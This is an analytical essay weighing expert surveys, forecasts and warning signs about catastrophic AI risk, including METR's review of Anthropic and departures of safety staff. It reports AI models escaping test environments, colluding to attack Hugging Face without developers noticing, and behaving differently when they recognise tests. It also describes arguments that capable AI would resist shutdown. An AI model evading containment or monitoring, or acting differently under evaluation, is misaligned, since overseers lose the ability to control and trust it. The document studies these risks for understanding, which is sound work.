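Dissenters faced penalties, including the loss of a fair hearing, at least to some degree in five of the eight errors and one of the three successes. But cranks also report suppression, sometimes truthfully. Miller describes the scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS as suppressed and marginalised, but they are still wrong. Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998, based on a study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, ten of his co-authors withdrew their support, and British regulators struck him off the medical register in 2010.

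Suppose that 1 in 20 people who reject a well-established view is right. If 50% of those who are right suffer for it, and so do 40% of those who are wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. Learning that a dissenter has suffered then raises the chance that they are right from 5% to only about 6%.

Documents are better evidence of suppression than the dissenter's own account, as in Patterson's case. But even proof of unfair treatment does not show that a dissenter is right. A more useful sign is whether the dissenter has offered a test that others can repeat. Regardless of how badly the profession had treated Marshall, other doctors could test his claim about ulcers by giving their patients antibiotics and seeing whether they recovered.

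When experts are punished for dissenting, the larger effect is to silence other experts, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence. Suppose ten specialists judge a claim independently, and each has a 5% chance of doubting it if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If they can speak freely, hearing no objections is about 21 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95¹⁰ ÷ 0.70¹⁰). If nine in ten doubters keep quiet to protect their funding, it is only about 1.3 times as likely (0.995¹⁰ ÷ 0.97¹⁰), so the agreement is almost worthless as evidence. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity risked being sent to a labour camp, so biologists' public support for the theory was almost no evidence that it was true.

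## Expert opinion on AI risk and how its forecasts have fared

Experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Well-informed people put the chance that it will cause human extinction anywhere from almost zero to more than half, and nobody can check those figures yet. Forecasts of how fast AI would improve are easier to check. In mathematics, most of them predicted progress years or decades later than it happened.

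### What the surveys found

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people in October 2023. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

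A University College London survey seems to show less concern among AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports the results. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Most (87%) thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as an ordinary technology, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future.

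The two results are compatible because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The London survey received 4,260 usable responses to almost 100,000 invitations, so the people who replied may not be typical.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

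The newest large panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

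| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk tournament, 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Middle 90%: about 1 in a million to 37% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| University College London, mid-2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
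| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Will AI kill over 10% of humanity by 2100? | Median 5% |

The two medians of 5% aren't directly comparable because the questions cover different outcomes. An AI system that took power without killing anyone would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in LEAP's. LEAP's question also includes a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity even if the rest recovered, which the AI Impacts survey would not count.

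The spread of answers is more revealing than the medians. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 2022 tournament, in which participants debated their forecasts for four months. The middle 90% of their extinction estimates still differed by a factor of almost 400,000, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero. That range is wider than the gap between the two meltdown estimates that nuclear regulators dismissed as useless in the 1960s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts made up about half of all the variation in forecasts in LEAP's first waves.

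Many respondents may not have a settled view. Sandkühler and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers about extinction, however, were similar across four wordings, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

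Researchers seem to agree more about some narrower questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at leading companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because of unemployment or misuse, without expecting extinction.

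Elites do not agree on AI's future either. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in 2026, they agreed on almost nothing except that governments were failing to keep up.

### Why some experts expect a catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, but they do not write its goals directly or understand how it works inside. The system may therefore have learned goals that only resemble the intended ones. If it became much more capable than humans, it could pursue those goals in ways that harmed people, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, so there might not be a second chance to correct the mistake.

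Each step is open to dispute. Training might give systems the intended goals well enough, or engineers might notice the problem in weaker systems and fix it. Much of the disagreement is about whether success with weaker systems would carry over to a system that could outwit its makers.

In an online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of consensus is itself a bad sign. In most fields, they say, disagreement about the basics is reassuring, because people can't make a technology very powerful without understanding it. Physicists could not have built an atomic bomb while they were still arguing about the nature of matter. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the disagreement comforting. Experts would also disagree about an imaginary danger, though,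 and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement alone does not prove their case.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton has said he personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. Bengio also warns of catastrophe and is especially worried about systems that act independently and may deceive people or resist being shut down. LeCun rejects these fears.

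Some AI safety researchers also give high figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He considered current models low-risk, so his fear is mainly about future systems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026) gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He thinks the decisive evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act.

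### Why others expect an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because even if AI methods improve suddenly, companies still have to turn them into products and people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

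Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures will lead people to adopt AI cautiously and keep control of it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

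Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities for the alternatives. Somebody could accept this outcome as the most likely and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. The dispute is therefore partly about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster, and partly about whether companies and countries would stay cautious while competing.

LeCun thinks that today's language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safe objectives into whatever replaces them. Many researchers have shared the first view. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI society, 76% of whom thought that simply scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

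James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies dismisses the danger altogether. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls it the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including 1960s forecasts of mass famine and the recurring fear that machines will abolish work. He is right that those disasters did not happen, but his list leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as those about lead and CFCs. Mazur judged more than half of the 31 health warnings he studied to be true.

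One of Lewis's examples also weakens his argument. He mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, citing Covid-19's death toll of 7 million. But that figure includes only the deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far wrong.

### Forecasts that were too slow

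Forecasts about AI's mathematical ability are easy to check because a proof is either correct or not. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

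Researchers were even further off about original mathematics. AI Impacts ran its next survey in late 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

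The proof was one of many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

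LEAP's experts did better than the researchers surveyed in 2024, but still expected slower progress than occurred. In August and September 2025, they put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, the highest quarter of forecasts were at least 50%, and the lowest quarter were 10% or less. The proof was therefore at least five times as likely under the highest forecasts as under the lowest, though a single event does not refute the lowest.

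Optimistic experts pointed to AI's medals in school contests and to the ease of checking a proof. Sceptics replied that these contests use known techniques, while Millennium problems need deep new ideas, and several thought that would require an entirely new kind of AI. That argument now looks wrong. Other sceptics noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which is a fair reason for a low forecast about the prize but has no bearing on when AI could do the mathematics.

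Progress outside pure mathematics was also faster than expected. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, scored his own and other people's forecasts. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

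Forecasts could be nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

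That survey defined AGI as AI that beats most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work at reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100, and the median forecast for when it would arrive, if it did, was 2050. Experts' expectations of AI's impact had risen only slightly since 2025, from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale.

These misses are correlated. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that a year later nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. A forecaster who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't would have underestimated revenue as well as progress in mathematics and programming. The record is therefore strong evidence that most people underestimated recent progress, but much weaker evidence that they will keep doing so.

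### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known people have also overestimated how quickly AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as failures. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so the 20% success rate does not describe forecasters in general.

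In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The same year, Ford promised driverless taxis by 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed the company developing the technology. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the delay on safety, since engineers could not let cars learn by crashing.

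This pattern supports part of their argument. AI has exceeded forecasts mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer and mistakes do little harm, and has fallen short of them in hospitals and on roads. Even the mathematical results have had little practical effect so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not greatly change employment or economic growth by 2026.

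The best-known scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, was also somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to 75%. Their revenue forecast, however, was too low. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

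Some feared harms did not occur either. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The company released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Prevention hardly explains the absence of harm, since anyone could use the full model from then on. The fear was premature but not baseless, because criminals and propagandists have since used much better models.

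### Why being right about speed does not settle the danger

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate, which is a good reason to take their next forecast of progress seriously. But extinction also depends on whether AI systems acquire harmful goals and whether people can stop them, and test scores do not measure either.

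LEAP's forecasts show how much the speed of AI progress alone affects experts' estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% overall. The estimate was 1% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. An expert with these views who became certain of rapid progress should therefore raise the overall estimate to 5%. Reaching Hinton's 50% would also require a different view of whether people can control such systems.

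Forecasts of human extinction from AI are hard to check because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one, and years without a disaster are only weak evidence against them. Suppose someone initially thought that two estimates of the chance of extinction within a decade, 10% and 0.1%, were equally likely to be correct. If the decade passed safely, they should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right.

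AI systems now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Two months earlier, one model had matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, which have answers within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds of question.

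Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. LEAP asked about a single AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. If such an event happened, both groups gave even odds that it would come by 2035. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 31% by 2035. Such an event would test whether experts can foresee harm from AI as well as progress in it. It would not show that extinction was likely, and some of LEAP's forecasters expect that it would push governments to act before anything worse happened.

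## The warning signs applied to both sides of the AI debate

One side of the AI debate claims that advanced AI has at least a few per cent chance of killing most people or permanently taking power from them. The other side claims that the chance is negligible, or that ordinary precautions will keep it small. Five of the seven warning signs count about equally against both claims. The other two count more against the reassuring claim, but in past cases neither sign distinguished errors from sound judgements well.

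| Warning sign | "AI may cause a catastrophe" | "The danger is small or manageable" | Counts more against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested assessor | Partly: some people gain from alarm | Yes: developers assess their own models | Reassurance |
| Penalised dissent | Little evidence | Partly: mainly at OpenAI | Reassurance |
| Narrow panel | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Single line of evidence | Partly | Partly | Neither |
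| Dropped caveats | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No test against outcomes | Mostly | Mostly | Neither |
| Vague quantity | Yes | Yes | Neither |

### Developers as judges of their own models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also test them for danger and decide whether to release them, and they have a great deal of money at stake. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. OpenAI was preparing an offering too, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). A share sale also gives a company some reason to be candid, because American law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. But a general warning in a prospectus costs a company much less than a finding that its newest model is too dangerous to use.

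The best evidence on how a company handles this conflict is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

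METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes simply add together, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

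In August, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in a private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

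The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

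This was METR's second criticism of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff. Anthropic's published judgements were therefore somewhat more reassuring than its evidence justified, as one would expect given its interests. However, two reports from one company are a small sample, and METR did not find that Anthropic had hidden a catastrophic risk.

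Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could conveniently give the same one, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case here.

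The arrangement was still better than the one for leaded petrol in the 1920s, when the Ethyl Corporation had a secret right to approve the Bureau of Mines' papers. METR controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Anthropic did not pay METR, but METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR depends on their goodwill for future access.

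### Who gains from the warnings?

Critics suspect the motives of people who warn about AI, too. They say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, that these companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals, and that safety researchers need the danger to be real because donors pay them to study it.

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is some evidence against the first charge. He wrote that his colleagues' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have gained full ownership of his Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments took his warning seriously. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. His case is also weak evidence about the motives of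 executives who keep their shares.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the second charge in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that tens of thousands of startups were his customers and that harming them "makes no sense for us", according to a report on MEXC. The disputed law, California's SB 53, also gives Sacks's charge little support. 404 Media explains that it requires only AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety protocols, which exempts nearly every startup. A broader law, such as one requiring a licence to train any large model, could still protect the companies that already had a licence.

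The third charge is partly true. Many independent safety researchers depend on a few donors who already think the danger is serious, and a researcher who found it negligible might have to look for other work. METR could have a similar bias, since its purpose is to study dangerous abilities. But Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

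Assessors' stakes in the outcome therefore count against both claims, but more heavily against the reassuring one, because the sums on that side are far larger and the developers control much of the evidence. Even so, this should change anyone's view only a little, because assessors with a stake were only slightly more common behind the past errors than behind the sound judgements.

### How AI companies have treated dissent

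Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused in April 2024, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to that article.

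The agreement could have silenced people even if OpenAI never used it, because they had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the company would enforce it. So the silence of people who left before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no concerns.

Coxon's case looks different, because he disagreed with his employer less about the danger than about whether to keep building. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported much of what he said about the danger. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he and Amodei had signed the same appeal to slow research on self-improving AI.

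He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would cut corners later, under pressure. Neither company immediately responded to his resignation. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

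David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken and that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. Both statements could be true if the dangers of the models were growing faster than the practices improved.

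OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions the dismissals but gives no evidence that they were connected to Robinson's departure. A company may dismiss people for leaking to punish dissent or to protect real secrets, and the public rarely learns enough to know which.

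On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. They could speak more freely outside and would no longer be helping to build the technology. But their departure would make the companies' own assessments less trustworthy. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and 30 of them leave. A staff survey would then show 29% worried (20 of 70) instead of 50%, although the danger is the same and nobody has changed their mind.

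### Whistleblower laws

Some whistleblowers at AI companies now have legal protection. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. In the European Union, the general law protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

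The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only their reports to managers or government authorities. Coxon researched how to train models and announced his fears on social media, so he would probably have met neither condition. A law of this kind also works best when an employee can point to a particular danger or broken rule, so it gives little help to someone like Robinson, who complained about a company's culture.

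### Do sceptics get a hearing?

People who think the danger is exaggerated also complain of being ignored. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of extinction let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people who studied AI's existing harms were left out. One such researcher, Timnit Gebru, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Gebru is also a prominent critic of the fear of extinction, but the dispute was not about that.

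Sceptics of AI risk may also keep quiet inside some companies. Marks wrote that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A junior researcher who found these concerns silly might hesitate to tell their boss so. But there is no well-known case of an AI company punishing someone for thinking the danger is small.

Neither side can fairly claim to be silenced. Outside the companies, sceptics have powerful allies. In September 2026, American officials won unanimous support from the G20 countries for guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Alarmed researchers also get plenty of attention, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views.

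### Which experts are missing?

The danger of advanced AI depends on whether training gives systems harmful goals, whether such systems could seize power, and whether people would stop them in time. Hardly anyone is an expert on all three questions. Machine learning researchers know the most about training. Specialists in computer security, weapons and infrastructure know more about what a hostile system could do, and economists and political scientists know more about how companies and governments would respond.

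Missing groups of experts are a warning sign that counts against both sides' claims. The alarmed side relies heavily on people who build or study AI models. It could use more people who run hospitals, power grids and armies, because they know how many obstacles a system would meet outside a computer. The reassuring side relies heavily on the history of earlier technologies. It could use more specialists in sabotage and security, who are used to opponents that look for gaps. Robinson pointed to another missing group when he said that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems for when people make mistakes.

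### How varied is the evidence?

People who warned of an AI catastrophe at first argued from theory that a capable system might pursue the wrong goals and resist correction. In 2026, some practical evidence supported their argument. OpenAI's models worked together to escape a secure testing environment and attack the AI company Hugging Face, without their developers noticing. Models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped their test environments. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the models to do this.

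These incidents show that developers could not reliably contain the models they already had. They are weaker evidence about what goals the models have, because some happened while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills, and a system that breaks rules to finish a task does not necessarily seek power. The inference that such a system would take control of the world still depends mostly on theory.

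The reassuring side also has more than one kind of evidence. Earlier technologies spread slowly, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though they concede the consequences can be worse when the models do not. But all of this evidence comes from older technologies or weaker AI systems. Both sides share this weakness, because they have to extrapolate from today's AI to something much more capable.

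### How caveats disappear

Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Hubinger supported him, but put the chance at more than 10% over the next ten years, a longer period. Someone who saw only Coxon's post could easily have concluded that most AI researchers expected to die by 2030.

METR's finding also lost caveats. The phrase "twice as fast" leaves out that METR meant well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) does report the lower estimate. Anthropic's August report lost a caveat in the reassuring direction, since the company told the public that the factor was below two but not that it might be higher. Dropped caveats are a good reason to read the original research, but they do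 not favour either side.

### What people can test before harm occurs

Researchers cannot test the whole claim that AI will or will not cause a catastrophe, but they can test parts of it. They can measure how fast models improve, whether models break rules when given the chance, and whether a monitoring system catches a model told to misbehave. The attack on Hugging Face was an unplanned test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the monitoring failed.

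Even if a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a harmful act, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful acts is below about 3 in 10,000. At a rate just under that limit, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day could commit about 300 harmful acts daily.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Coxon called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks provide useful evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more of them will not help.

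Some tests have also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report by ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models did too well for the tests to show how capable they were. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence.

OpenAI's alternative is to release models, look for problems and improve its safeguards. Engineers have made many products safer by doing this, and it gives quick feedback on small failures. It is a reasonable way to learn about harms that people can survive, but Robinson pointed out that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

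Both sides could do more to test their views against evidence. If the pessimists are right, methods that control one generation of models will probably often fail on the next. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that AI is a "normal technology", hospitals, banks and armies will probably be slow to give AI systems authority over dangerous decisions. Researchers could start checking both predictions now.

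### Terms without agreed meanings

When OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". A few months earlier, the median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel had expected AGI in 2050, if it came at all. Huang has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and he and the panel may disagree about some of the facts, but much of the difference is probably in how they define AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI already exists cannot usefully compare forecasts of what it will do.

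Even "faster" is ambiguous. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Both could be true, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run, and may learn nothing from it.

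"Manageable" is as vague as "catastrophic". One person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might call the danger manageable, while another with the same estimate calls it an emergency. Among the eleven past cases, vague quantities appeared only in those where experts were wrong, and this warning sign applies fully to both claims about AI.

### The year 2000 comparison

People who think AI fears are overblown cite Y2K as an expensive panic, and people who want more safety work cite it as a disaster that preparation prevented. The comparison fits in some ways. Some of the people giving warnings stood to profit, nobody could test every connected system together, and if no AI disaster happened, people would again argue about whether the precautions had worked.

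But programmers could reproduce the Y2K fault by setting a clock forward, and they knew how to repair it. Experts disagree about whether AI has a fault at all, and those who think it has one do not know how to fix it. Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Y2K also had a fixed date, after which anyone could see what had happened. Warnings about AI have no such date, so someone who wrongly predicts disaster can keep saying it is still to come, and a government cannot know when it has done enough.

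The incentives differ too. In the 1990s, managers preparing for Y2K expected to be blamed if they skipped a repair and a system failed, so they repaired too much. AI companies fear losing ground to a rival if they slow down, which pushes them towards doing too little about risks. Anyone who uses Y2K to argue that institutions always overreact to warnings about computers has to explain why AI companies would overreact when that could mean losing the market.

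### The Asilomar comparison

Some of the people building AI in 2026 have asked to slow it down, as some recombinant DNA researchers did with their own technology in 1974. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies (more than 1,300, according to Nolan) called on the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

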